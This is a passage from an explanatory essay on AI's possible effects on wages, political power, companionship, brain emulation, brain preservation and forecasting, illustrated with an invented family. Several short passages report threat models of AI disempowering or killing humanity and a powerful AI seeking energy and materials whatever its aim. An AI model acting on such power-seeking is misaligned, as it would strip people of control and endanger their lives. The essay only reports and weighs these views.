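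| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then the hard ones slowly | They collapse, then begin to recover in about year 9 |

If the bout of automation began in 2026, the employee's pay would start to recover when they were about 49. In the two AGI scenarios, their pay would not return to its old level unless machines also became more productive. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that wages can fall even if some tasks always need people.

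Korinek and Suh also find that a fixed supply of land or minerals makes these results worse, because it limits how many machines anyone can build. Wages then peak after about ten years, even under business as usual. They find that wages would keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for humans, such as those of judges and priests. Slower automation would also help workers, but it would sacrifice a growing amount of output.

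### A level wage and a vanishing share

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a less gloomy conclusion about wages. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work and that the supply of computing keeps growing. People still earn wages because computing is never free. An employer will pay a person up to the value of the computing that would otherwise do the job.

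In the simplest version of his model, let Q be the economy's stock of computing and H the amount of computing needed to replace all its workers. If each unit of computing produces A dollars a year, then

output = A × (Q + H)

total wages = A × H

labour's share of income = H ÷ (Q + H)

Suppose a town has 100 workers, replacing each one would take 10 units of computing, and each unit produces $5,000 a year. Each worker earns $50,000, and H is 1,000. The town starts with 500 units of computing and adds 30 per cent every year.

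| Year | Units of computing | Wage | Wage if each unit also gets 2% more productive a year | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 67% |
| 11 | About 9,000 | $50,000 | $62,000 | 10% |
| 20 | About 95,000 | $50,000 | $74,000 | 1% |
| 29 | About 1,008,000 | $50,000 | $89,000 | 0.1% |

The town's workers take no pay cut, but their share of all income falls from two-thirds to a thousandth. They might still be able to afford goods that machines can make in any quantity, but they would struggle to outbid the owners of computing for a house with a garden.

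Some jobs might never be worth automating. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. Fortune (2026) summarises this as a prediction that most jobs won't be important enough to automate. That could protect waiters' jobs, but it limits their pay, because a high enough wage would make automation worthwhile.

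Restrepo argues that total wages could not fall below their level before AI, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to and earn their old wages. An individual worker's wage could still fall. If engineers halved the computing needed for the employee's kind of work and for nothing else, the employee's wage would fall by about half. Restrepo expects gradual changes if computing is scarce, but sudden losses of income if it is plentiful and each new algorithm immediately takes over a type of work.

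His argument also assumes that only computing and human skill are scarce. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers in the AI-free zone would have to rent machinery, and its price would have roughly tripled. With the starting values used above, the rent would exceed the value of everything the zone produced. Workers who needed land or energy would face the same problem, though Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of both.

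Physical work might preserve more of labour's share of income. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to include manual tasks that remain much harder to automate than mental ones. If people keep doing some essential physical tasks, labour's share need not fall to zero. A plumber might then do better than the employee, at least until robots can do plumbing.

### Who would own the computing power

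If almost all income goes to the owners of computing, a family's living standard depends on what it owns or what the government gives it. The employee's pension fund probably holds shares in some of the companies that would benefit. A neighbour who rents a flat and has no savings would own nothing comparable. Restrepo suggests that governments could pay everyone a universal income, or treat computing as a public resource, like land, and share its returns.

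In the invented town, paying each worker an extra $50,000 a year would cost $5 million, twice the entire income from computing in year 0. By year 11 a tax of about 11 per cent on computing income would cover it, and by year 20 about 1 per cent would be enough. A rich AI economy could easily afford to support its people, but those who lost their jobs early might need help before the money existed.

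A government can also tax only the people and companies it has the power to collect from. If the data centres and their owners were in another country, the town's residents might lose their wages and their government might have almost nothing to tax.

### What employment figures show in 2026

The employment evidence so far is mixed. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated their "Canaries" study under a title that begins "No Widespread Displacement". But they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Companies may find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss experienced staff. That would spare the employee for now but be worse for the child, who will turn 22 in 2040.

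Older research points the other way. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a study that found employment rose in European jobs more exposed to AI, mainly in higher-skilled occupations. The study covers the years before generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, so its findings may have little bearing on today's systems.

Higher productivity at one task doesn't always lead to more finished work. MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. People may still be the bottleneck in testing a program or deciding what it should do.

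None of this shows which of Korinek and Suh's scenarios is under way. Wages rise at first in both their business-as-usual and baseline AGI scenarios, so a healthy job market today is compatible with either.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Redistribution requires a government that wants it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken that motive even if no machine tried to seize power. People influence governments and companies openly by voting, striking or boycotting products. They also have influence because neither can function without them.

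A government needs citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff its offices. Rulers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order. Rulers of countries that live mainly on oil money depend less on their citizens. They can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less reason to listen to everyone else.

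In the invented town, a 20 per cent tax on all income would raise $1 million from wages and about $95 million from computing in year 20. A minister who had to offend either the workers or the owners of the computing would have a strong budgetary reason to offend the workers. The workers could still vote, but a strike would cost the government very little.

Kulveit and colleagues think the usual remedies could make this worse. If government payments replace lost wages, citizens depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising. Automated surveillance and policing could stop protests early. Competition discourages companies and countries from keeping people in charge, since the companies may lose customers and the countries may fall behind their rivals.

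Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people stay comfortable but have less and less influence over what the economy produces or what governments do. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until even necessities become unaffordable. They believe this could end in human extinction.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that somebody would still own the machines. If AI systems don't own property, their earnings go to human owners, and governments can tax those earnings. The leaders of powerful countries and AI companies also seem unlikely to let themselves lose control, especially if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. The essay therefore considers extreme concentration of power among a few people about ten times as likely as the disempowerment of everyone by well-behaved AI. This is a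 good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but our family, who are not among those few, could still lose theirs.

Oil states are also an imperfect comparison. Norway was an established democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in where government revenue comes from, at least while citizens still provide some of it.

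Another objection is that people would resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. Workers organise, voters change their minds and governments reverse policies. The local opposition that stopped some American data-centre projects in early 2026 is a small example. Jedlička adds that the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause social upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money.

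Kulveit and colleagues could reply that resistance gets harder as people's work matters less, so the disagreement is largely about timing. If people object while employers and armies still need them, they have a good chance of changing the outcome. But if they stay comfortable as their influence declines, they might not become alarmed until they have lost most of that leverage.

### Whom people would live among

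AI could also take over some of the roles of friends and relatives. Kulveit and colleagues report that companies already offer AI romantic partners and that a growing number of people describe AI models as close friends. They don't estimate how many people rely on such companions or say whether those people see less of others as a result. AI companions are attractive because they can be patient and available at any hour, while the employee has a job and a child to look after.

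An AI companion might fill the parent's lonely hours, or give the family an excuse to visit less. The child could grow up with AI friends who never get bored or need anything in return, and so get less practice with people who do. Jedlička lists both attachment to AI and reaction against it among the forces that could shape the future, so some families might embrace these companions while others reject them. If many people withdrew from one another, they would find it harder to organise a union or a protest.

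### Three outcomes for one family

Suppose AI of the kind Amodei describes arrives in 2033. In a good outcome, the AI does what people want, medicine advances as fast as Amodei hopes, and governments share the income from computing. In a middling outcome, medicine improves more slowly, wages stay level, and elections continue but have less and less effect. In a bad outcome, Yudkowsky and Soares are right and everyone dies that year. The last column assumes each person would otherwise have lived to 85.

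| | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, 47 in 2033 | Loses the job but receives a good income, and faces much less risk of cancer by 57 | Keeps a similar salary, but can no longer compete for scarce things such as land | Loses 38 years |
| Child, 15 in 2033 | Reaches 25 with a chance of living to 150 | Struggles to find a first skilled job, and relies on family savings or state payments | Loses 70 years |
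| Parent, 82 in 2033 | Benefits if they live to between 87 and 92 and have no irreversible damage | Gets somewhat better care, perhaps with an AI for company | Loses 3 years |

The child has the most to gain or lose. The parent would lose little time in the bad outcome but might also die before the best treatments arrived. The employee's position depends heavily on the years just after 2033, when wages might be falling but the income from computing might still be too small to replace them.

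Even the good outcome doesn't guarantee the family a political voice. A government could pay generously and provide excellent medicine while ignoring its citizens' views, and the family would have little power to object if the payments stopped. The middling outcome might be the hardest to resist, because in any given year the employee would still have a salary and a vote, and nothing would seem badly wrong.

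## Which would come first, emulation or superintelligence

All three of those outcomes begin with AI in 2033, and none includes mind uploading. Most forecasts put superintelligence before emulation, but that order isn't certain, and the family would face a different future if emulation came first.

In Hanson's economy, the employee would lose their salary to copies of a few hundred exceptional people. Those copies would at least have human memories and motives. But an employer who already had capable AI would have little reason to pay for a copied lawyer, so Hanson's economy could exist only if emulation arrived well before such AI.

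The first emulations would also be expensive to run. Schons's estimate for a simple human brain model is 20,000 graphics processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour each, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, while the employee earns about $25. Computing would have to become 1,600 times cheaper before the emulation cost less than the employee. If prices halved every two years, that would take about 21 years.

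If AI came first, people would probably want emulation as a way to live longer, not as a source of labour. AI might solve the remaining scientific problems within the employee's lifetime, but the employee might still never get to upload. Governments could ban the procedure, companies could decide that too few people would pay for it, or a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone first.

### Whether to hope for emulation first

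In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers several reasons to prefer that emulation come first. Emulations would start with human motives, and people understand human minds better than they would understand a newly invented kind. The transition might also be slower, which would give people more time to adapt.

Human motives would not guarantee that an emulation was safe, because people often abuse great power. An emulation might also differ from the person scanned. Drugs that act on a few kinds of molecule can change somebody's mood and judgement, so small errors in simulating the brain's chemistry might do the same. Whoever controlled the computer could also alter the emulation deliberately.

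Bostrom also points out that emulation would probably not prevent superintelligence, so people would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose that going straight to superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that an era of emulations carries a 10 per cent risk. Developing emulation first would be safer only if it reduced the later risk from AI to below about 11 per cent. Emulations might manage that by doing years of safety research in a few weeks, but they could speed up the development of dangerous AI in the same way.

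Another danger is that researchers could learn enough about the brain to improve AI without learning enough to emulate anyone. Bostrom worried that this might produce "neuromorphic" AI, which would borrow some of the brain's methods but not a particular person's values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the EA Forum, similarly accepts that a complete human emulation would be very helpful, but claims that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would be harmful, and that a research project is much more likely to end up in that range.

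This argument is weaker in 2026 than in 2014, when Bostrom published his book. AI companies have made rapid progress without a wiring map of any mammal's brain, so a little more neuroscience might not speed them up much. Neuroscience could matter more if current methods stopped improving.

### Forecasts for a human emulation

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) estimates when emulation might arrive by simulating many possible histories. Each simulation uses random values for uncertain quantities, such as future funding or the amount of detail an emulation needs. The paper found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if emulation is feasible at all. People often quote 2064 without this condition or its source.

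In his model, computers could also become far more powerful than an emulation requires before scanning and neuroscience catch up. The first emulations might then be cheap to copy almost immediately, and the employee would not have the 21 years of protection in the earlier example.

In *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie asked neuroscientists when somebody would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human. They defined an emulation as a digital brain that reproduces the original's internal workings so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. The table gives the median answers.

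| Species | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are less precise than they look because the neuroscientists had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 to 2150, so "2125" could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137. The survey had 312 respondents, but only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the other neuroscientists contacted took part.

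Schons is much more optimistic. He suggests that accurate emulations could arrive within three to eight years for a fruit fly or similarly small animal, in the 2030s for a mouse and by the late 2040s for a human. He allows for an error of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Schons expects an emulation of a generic human brain, while the neuroscientists' definition requires a match to a particular one. Schons also changed his mind quickly, having found the whole idea absurd in 2023.

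### How these dates compare with forecasts for AI

Most forecasts put human-level AI earlier than brain emulation, and those forecasts have been moving earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers fell by 13 years, to 2047, between two editions a year apart. They add that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years.

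In "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute set a demanding standard, under which AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050. Together, these answers imply a chance of only about 40 per cent by 2050. The institute's "What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research..." (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

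Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead track a narrower measure, METR's time horizon, in the AI Futures Project's "Q1 2026 Timelines Update" (April 2026). They estimate that it doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which would mean six- to eightfold growth in a year.

| Forecast | What would have to exist | Year | Employee's age | Child's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus median, July 2026 | General AI, by the platform's criteria | 2032 | 46 | 14 |
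| AI researchers' median, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 | 61 | 29 |
| Schons, 2026 | Emulation of a generic human brain | Late 2040s | About 62 | About 30 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if by 2100 | 64 | 32 |
| Neuroscientists, 2024, 10% chance | Emulation that behaves just like the original | 2075 | 89 | 57 |
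| Neuroscientists, 2024, 50% chance | Emulation that behaves just like the original | 2125 | 139 | 107 |

Unless AI development is halted, emulation comes first only if an optimistic forecast for emulation and a cautious one for AI are both right. Even then, it would lead by only about two years, far too short a time for Hanson's emulation economy to develop unless computing had already become very cheap. A long international halt to AI development could also put emulation first, if the halt did not cover brain research.

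### How much AI could shorten the wait

If AI arrives first, it could bring emulation closer. It already traces neurons, and it could also plan experiments and fit models to the results. Schons expects extraordinary gains in some of these steps, but he doubts they will shorten the project much, because dozens of steps must be done in sequence and many involve handling living or preserved tissue.

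Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that photographing a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. A human brain has at least 2,000 times the volume, so photographing one in the same time would take at least 40,000 microscopes. AI might design a faster microscope, but a factory would still have to build thousands of them, and technicians would still have to wait for chemicals to soak into the tissue.

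Experiments on living animals would be even harder to speed up. To find out how connections between neurons change over a month of learning, researchers have to watch an animal learn for a month, even if they study many animals at once. Because scanning destroys the brain, a team that failed to record an important molecule could not scan the same brain again. A careful team would therefore want a successful mouse emulation before it scanned a person.

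Suppose AI arrives in 2033, and without it the first human emulation would have arrived in 2125, the neuroscientists' date. That leaves 92 years of work. If AI made all of that work ten times as fast, as Amodei hopes it will in biology, the first emulation would arrive in about 2042, when the employee would be 56, the child 24 and the parent 91. If half the work had to continue at its old speed, it would arrive in about 2084, when the employee would be 98 and the child 66. Some of the neuroscientists may already have allowed for help from AI, which would make both dates too early.

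### Preserving a brain after death

The parent will quite possibly die before even the earlier of those dates. Somebody in that position can arrange to have their brain preserved in the hope of being revived one day, though nobody has been revived so far. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports that organisations have preserved several hundred people and that thousands more have signed up.

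In one preservation method, technicians replace the blood with a kind of antifreeze and cool the body until its water turns into a glass-like solid. This prevents ice from forming and crushing the cells. The other method begins with aldehydes, chemicals that lock proteins in place. Technicians can then add antifreeze and store the brain in the cold. Aldehydes preserve the brain's structure very well, but nobody knows how to reverse their effects, so people who choose this method usually hope for an emulation. McKenzie and colleagues found that biostasis practitioners considered emulation the form of revival most likely to come first, and repair by molecule-sized machines almost as feasible.

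*Brain Freeze*, by Song and Dever, gives a rule of thumb that chemical reactions run half as fast for every 10 °C drop in temperature. Liquid nitrogen, at −196 °C, is 233 degrees colder than a living body, so decay would be about ten million times slower. A century in liquid nitrogen would do about as much chemical damage as five minutes at body temperature. In an ordinary freezer at −35 °C, a century would equal about eight months at body temperature, so a brain kept there would also need chemical fixation.

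Preservation has to start very quickly. Future Timeline (2026) describes a pig study in which Song and her colleagues could trace the wiring of preserved brains if preservation began within about 14 minutes of the heart stopping. Song co-founded Nectome, a brain preservation company, and other scientists had not yet reviewed the study when the website Formosa Deportiva reported on it in 2026.

Few people die with a trained brain preservation team beside them. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in her early fifties with a fatal nerve disease who chose to have her brain preserved at a German university hospital. Doctors told her that reading out memories or restoring brain function was speculation about the distant future. They removed her brain 20 hours after her death. A tiny sample still showed synapses,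 but the tissue around them was full of small holes.

The delay may have mattered a great deal. McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners how long after death a cooled brain would become too damaged for anyone to trace 95 per cent of its synapses, even with future technology. Most thought the chance of this would reach 50 per cent between three hours and five days, and the most common answer was 12 to 24 hours.

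### Whether the memories would still be there

Long-term memories can survive a pause in brain activity. In some operations, surgeons cool patients until their hearts and brain activity stop for half an hour, and the patients routinely recover. *Structural brain preservation*, a review of the field, adds that some avalanche victims have kept their memories and personality after long periods without blood flow to the brain. These cases suggest that the brain stores memories in its structure, but none of these brains were treated with fixative or antifreeze.

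In the closest test, which *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes, worms learned a behaviour before freezing and still showed it after scientists revived them. The scientist who ran the experiment co-wrote the article, no other team has repeated the work, and a worm's nervous system is far simpler than a person's.

Nobody has yet convincingly read a complex memory from a preserved brain. Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation plan to offer a $100,000 prize to the first team that does. If a researcher could tell from a dead mouse's brain which route the animal had learned through a maze, the case for preservation would be much stronger. Repeated failures, even with good brain maps, would count against it.

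Expert opinion is the best available guide for now. The median neuroscientist gave a 40 per cent chance that researchers could in theory build an accurate emulation from a well-preserved brain. The median estimate rose to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded the same brain while it was alive, which nobody can yet do for a whole human brain. On the easier task of recovering at least some memories, answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent, so few neuroscientists gave an answer near the median of 41 per cent.

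Doctors were more doubtful. In October 2025 Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 334 American physicians to imagine an elderly patient whose brain had been preserved within minutes, with its synapses and main molecules intact. The physicians' median estimate of the chance that enough memory and personality remained for revival to be possible one day was 25.5 per cent. Asked about revival more generally, 28 per cent called it plausible and 47 per cent implausible. Those who knew more about preservation tended to give higher estimates, perhaps because knowledge makes people more hopeful or because hopeful people read more about it. Two of the three researchers behind both surveys work for organisations that study or promote preservation.

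About 71 per cent of the physicians would allow a dying patient to take an anti-clotting drug solely to improve preservation. For patients who had chosen an assisted death, 44 per cent thought it should be legal to begin preservation while the patient was unconscious but the heart was still beating, and 29 per cent disagreed. Current law requires technicians to wait, which uses up part of the 14 minutes.

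### What the parent would be paying for

Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* page lists prices of $45,000 for a brain and $100,000 for a whole body. Most of the $45,000 covers getting technicians to the patient quickly. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges $28,000 to $45,000, according to Formosa Deportiva.

*How likely is brain preservation to work*, an essay by one of the researchers who surveyed the neuroscientists, treats their 40 per cent as the chance of meeting one of several conditions for reviving the parent. Suppose the family gives a 50 per cent chance that a team arrives in time and preserves the brain well, a 40 per cent chance that the brain then contains enough information, a 50 per cent chance that it stays safe until emulation is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that somebody then chooses to revive the parent. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 5 per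 cent. The family would be paying about nine-tenths of the employee's yearly salary for that chance of an emulation, which might or might not be the parent.

Storing the brains safely might be harder than it sounds. If the parent dies at 85, in 2036, the brain would have to last 89 years to reach the neuroscientists' median date. The Cryonics Institute, founded in 1976, has existed for only 50. If the employee and the child also died at 85, their brains would need 54 and 22 years of storage. If AI caused a catastrophe that killed everyone alive in the meantime, nobody would be left to maintain any of the three brains.

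The employee and the child can wait to see whether anyone emulates a mouse or reads a memory from a preserved brain, but the parent has less time. Signing up with Sparks Brain Preservation is free, so the parent could fill in the forms now and decide later whether to pay the $45,000. But unless they arranged for a team to be nearby when they died, their brain might be preserved more like the German patient's than the pigs'.

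## Whether radical futures can be predicted

The 5 per cent chance of reviving the parent came from multiplying four guesses, and the date of 2125 was also a guess. Such forecasts can go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as poor data or wishful thinking. Vinge thought there was a deeper problem, that people cannot foresee a world run by minds cleverer than their own.

### Vinge's argument

Vinge first met the problem as a young science-fiction writer. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, quotes his account of trying to write about somebody with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that more and more writers felt an "opaque wall across the future", because even their most careful extrapolations soon led to something they couldn't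 know.

His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Once minds much cleverer than ours exist, they will largely decide what happens.
2. People cannot foresee what much cleverer minds will do.
3. People therefore cannot foresee what will happen once such minds exist.

The first premise could be false. A program could be brilliant at proving theorems without controlling anything, and people might keep the important decisions for themselves.

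Vinge supported the second premise by comparing people with animals. In a 2008 interview included in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. Hanson had objected to this comparison ten years earlier. A goldfish apparently can't grasp any abstract idea, whereas people have language and can often follow an explanation of something they could never have invented. An eight-year-old, for example, could not have discovered vaccination but can understand roughly how it works. This is a good reason to think people could learn to understand superhuman minds, but a weaker reason to think they could predict them, since the explanation might come only afterwards.

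### Predicting the winner without the moves

Chess is a better test of the second premise. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. A poor player trying to predict their moves will guess the same way for both, choosing whatever looks strongest to a poor player, but can still be fairly sure that Kasparov will win.

*Vingean uncertainty* gives an example using Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5 per cent chance. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your predictions for any single turn are the same for both machines, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it has probably found something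 you missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

The second premise is therefore too strong. People can sometimes foresee what a cleverer mind will achieve without foreseeing how, if they know what it wants and that it can get it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can predict that you will reach the airport without being able to predict the turns your friend will take.

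People can infer little about daily life from this kind of prediction. Suppose the employee knew that a superintelligent planner wanted to halve their city's energy use and would succeed. They still wouldn't know whether the planner would insulate their house, close their office or move everybody into flats. Similarly, a chess spectator who knows that White will win can't say which white pieces will still be on the board at the end.

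Chess is also unusually easy to predict, because everyone knows what the players want. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that developers can't read a trained AI's aims from its numbers. But some guesses don't depend on knowing the final aim. Somebody who found a giant alien machine with pipes and superconducting cables could infer that its makers wanted to move electricity efficiently, whatever they used it for. Similarly, a powerful AI would probably seek energy and materials, whatever its aim. A more serious difficulty is that there might be many superhuman AIs with different aims. When two equally strong chess machines play each other, even the winner is hard to predict.

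Vinge's considered view was milder than his talk of a wall. In *Singularity*, a contribution to an online discussion of his ideas, Vinge (1998) claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson (1998), in a posting to the same discussion also called *Singularity*, found this wording hard to object to.

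The milder claim also avoids a problem that Bostrom pointed out at the time. If nobody could know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody would have any reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't tell which actions would help.

### What Hanson holds fixed

Hanson tries to predict strange societies from rules that should apply to them as well as to us. His firmest rules come from physics. For example, no mind, however clever, can send a signal faster than light, and he could use that limit to work out how close together ems would have to live to talk.

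His economic rules need more assumptions. His prediction about wages, for example, depends on many sellers competing to offer copies. A single government or company that controlled all the computers could set a different price. His descriptions of how ems would love, worship and make friends are even less secure, because they assume that ems would remain psychologically much like people.

Caplan praised the approach in an Econlib post on the day *The Age of Em* was published, calling it "hard social science fiction". Writers of ordinary hard science fiction try to respect the known laws of physics, and Hanson tries to respect the findings of social science too. In a passage Caplan quotes, Hanson says he first looks for what is likely to happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. He argues that it is hard to say which way to push the future without some idea of where it would go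 otherwise.

Hanson forecasts what would happen if no one made special efforts to change the outcome. This is sensible, but it makes the forecast conditional. Governments and voters do make such efforts. A worldwide ban on copying, for example, would make much of his book irrelevant without showing that he had reasoned badly.

Forecasts can also lose their qualifications before publication. In a blog post about his 2008 magazine article on the singularity, Hanson noted that the published version was "a bit too" bold. He had written in his last draft that our grandchildren's economy "may" follow an upheaval as dramatic as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but in print he expected a more dramatic one. The post also quotes Vinge, who admired the article's insights but thought that "weirdness necessarily leaks" into its later part.

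### How quickly assumptions multiply

Critics of detailed scenarios often object that each added detail is another chance to be wrong. Suppose Hanson's em economy requires five things: emulation is possible, it arrives before other human-level AI, copies are cheap, governments allow copying, and competition then sets wages. If each has an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is only 33 per cent, the same as for Yudkowsky and Soares's five premises at those odds. With ten such steps, it would be 11 per cent. A person can therefore think every step likely and still have good reason to think the whole scenario unlikely. Hanson doesn't deny this, and in the book he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions are true, and at least 10 per cent whether or not they are.

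The calculation is easy to misuse, however. It requires the chance of each step given that the earlier steps have happened, and people often supply the chance of each step considered alone. Those can be very different, because steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the world is friendly to emulation, in which case each of the five steps has a 95 per cent chance of success. Otherwise each has only a 20 per cent chance. Considered alone, every step still has an 80 per cent chance:

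(0.8 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.80

But the chance that all five succeed is now

(0.8 × 0.95⁵) + (0.2 × 0.2⁵) = 0.62

This is almost twice the earlier answer. If we know only that each of five steps, considered alone, has an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all five happen could be anything from 0 to 80 per cent.

People also choose which steps to list. A sceptic can get a lower probability by dividing one obstacle into four, or by describing only one route to an outcome that has several. If two independent routes to human-level AI each have a 33 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55 per cent. But extra routes only support the broad claim that machines will match people in some way, not the specific prediction that ems will do it and then earn barely enough to cover their running costs.

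### Failed prophecies and past transitions

Another way to judge a forecast is to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Someone planning a kitchen refit, for example, can ask how long other people's took. For a singularity, the answer depends heavily on which past cases seem similar.

In his critique on Econlib, Caplan counts monthly economic doubling among fantastic claims. He argues that the best clue available is that almost all such claims are false, so the prior probability (the probability before looking at the specific evidence) is close to zero. There have been many such claims. The American preacher William Miller persuaded thousands of people that Christ would return by 1844. Good thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge mentioned the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty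 years.

The same prediction of another great acceleration looks almost ordinary when Hanson compares it with the arrival of farming and industry, after which growth became many times faster.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose two people examine the same evidence, which is 20 times as likely if a great acceleration is coming as if it isn't.

| | Compares it with fantastic claims | Compares it with growth transitions |
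|---|---|---|
| Probability before the evidence | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3 |
| Odds before the evidence | 1 to 999 | 1 to 2 |
| Odds after the evidence | 20 to 999 | 20 to 2 |
| Probability after the evidence | 2% | 91% |

Averaging the two answers would give about 46 per cent, but that number would mostly express uncertainty about which comparison to make.

Each comparison has a weakness. Failed prophecies are good evidence that people who announce dates are unreliable, but weaker evidence about the event itself. Many inventors promised powered flight and failed before somebody achieved it in 1903. The two growth transitions give little idea of when a third would come. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) expected faster growth in "roughly another century and a half", or around 2150. In a later statement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he put the change in "the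 next few centuries" and expected it to last about a decade. Vinge, who also considered accelerating progress, had given a range of 2005 to 2030.

Asking what caused the earlier cases is more informative. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), Hanson says that growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas, but speeds up as a larger economy can explore more ideas. A list of prophecies or revolutions can't show whether AI would strengthen the second effect enough to overcome the first, but researchers can partly measure this.

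### Why strange futures are hard to judge

People can also misjudge an argument because its conclusion sounds absurd. In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed logically from premises. One valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion ran roughly as follows: nothing nutritious is cheap, some vitamin tablets are cheap, so some vitamin tablets are not nutritious. People accepted 89 per cent of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56 per cent of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. They also accepted 71 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 10 per cent of invalid arguments with unbelievable ones.

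Ridicule or enthusiasm may therefore lead people to misjudge whether an argument for mind uploading is sound. An absurd conclusion can still be a good reason to recheck the premises. In the vitamin example, the logic is valid but the first premise is false.

Vivid detail causes the opposite mistake, making an event seem more likely than it is. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a conference on forecasting. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because every case of invasion and suspension is also a case of suspension. Yet the average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for a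 suspension and 0.47 per cent for an invasion followed by a suspension.

The invasion made the story easier to believe by giving a reason for it. Karnofsky's sketch of Alice waking on a mountainside can make uploading easier to believe in, and an invented employee with a mortgage can do the same for automation. Such stories help people see what a future would involve, but the details shouldn't make that future seem more likely.

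Distance in time also affects judgement. Nira Liberman, Michael Sagristano and Yaacov Trope reported in 2002 that people sorted the items needed for an event, such as a camping trip, into fewer, broader groups when the event was further away. Thinking in broad categories makes it easy to overlook practical obstacles. According to AI Impacts, Hanson thinks people are consistently overconfident about things that are abstract and far away. He also says people shouldn't believe AI researchers who give a timescale of 50 years, because rewording the question changes the answer.

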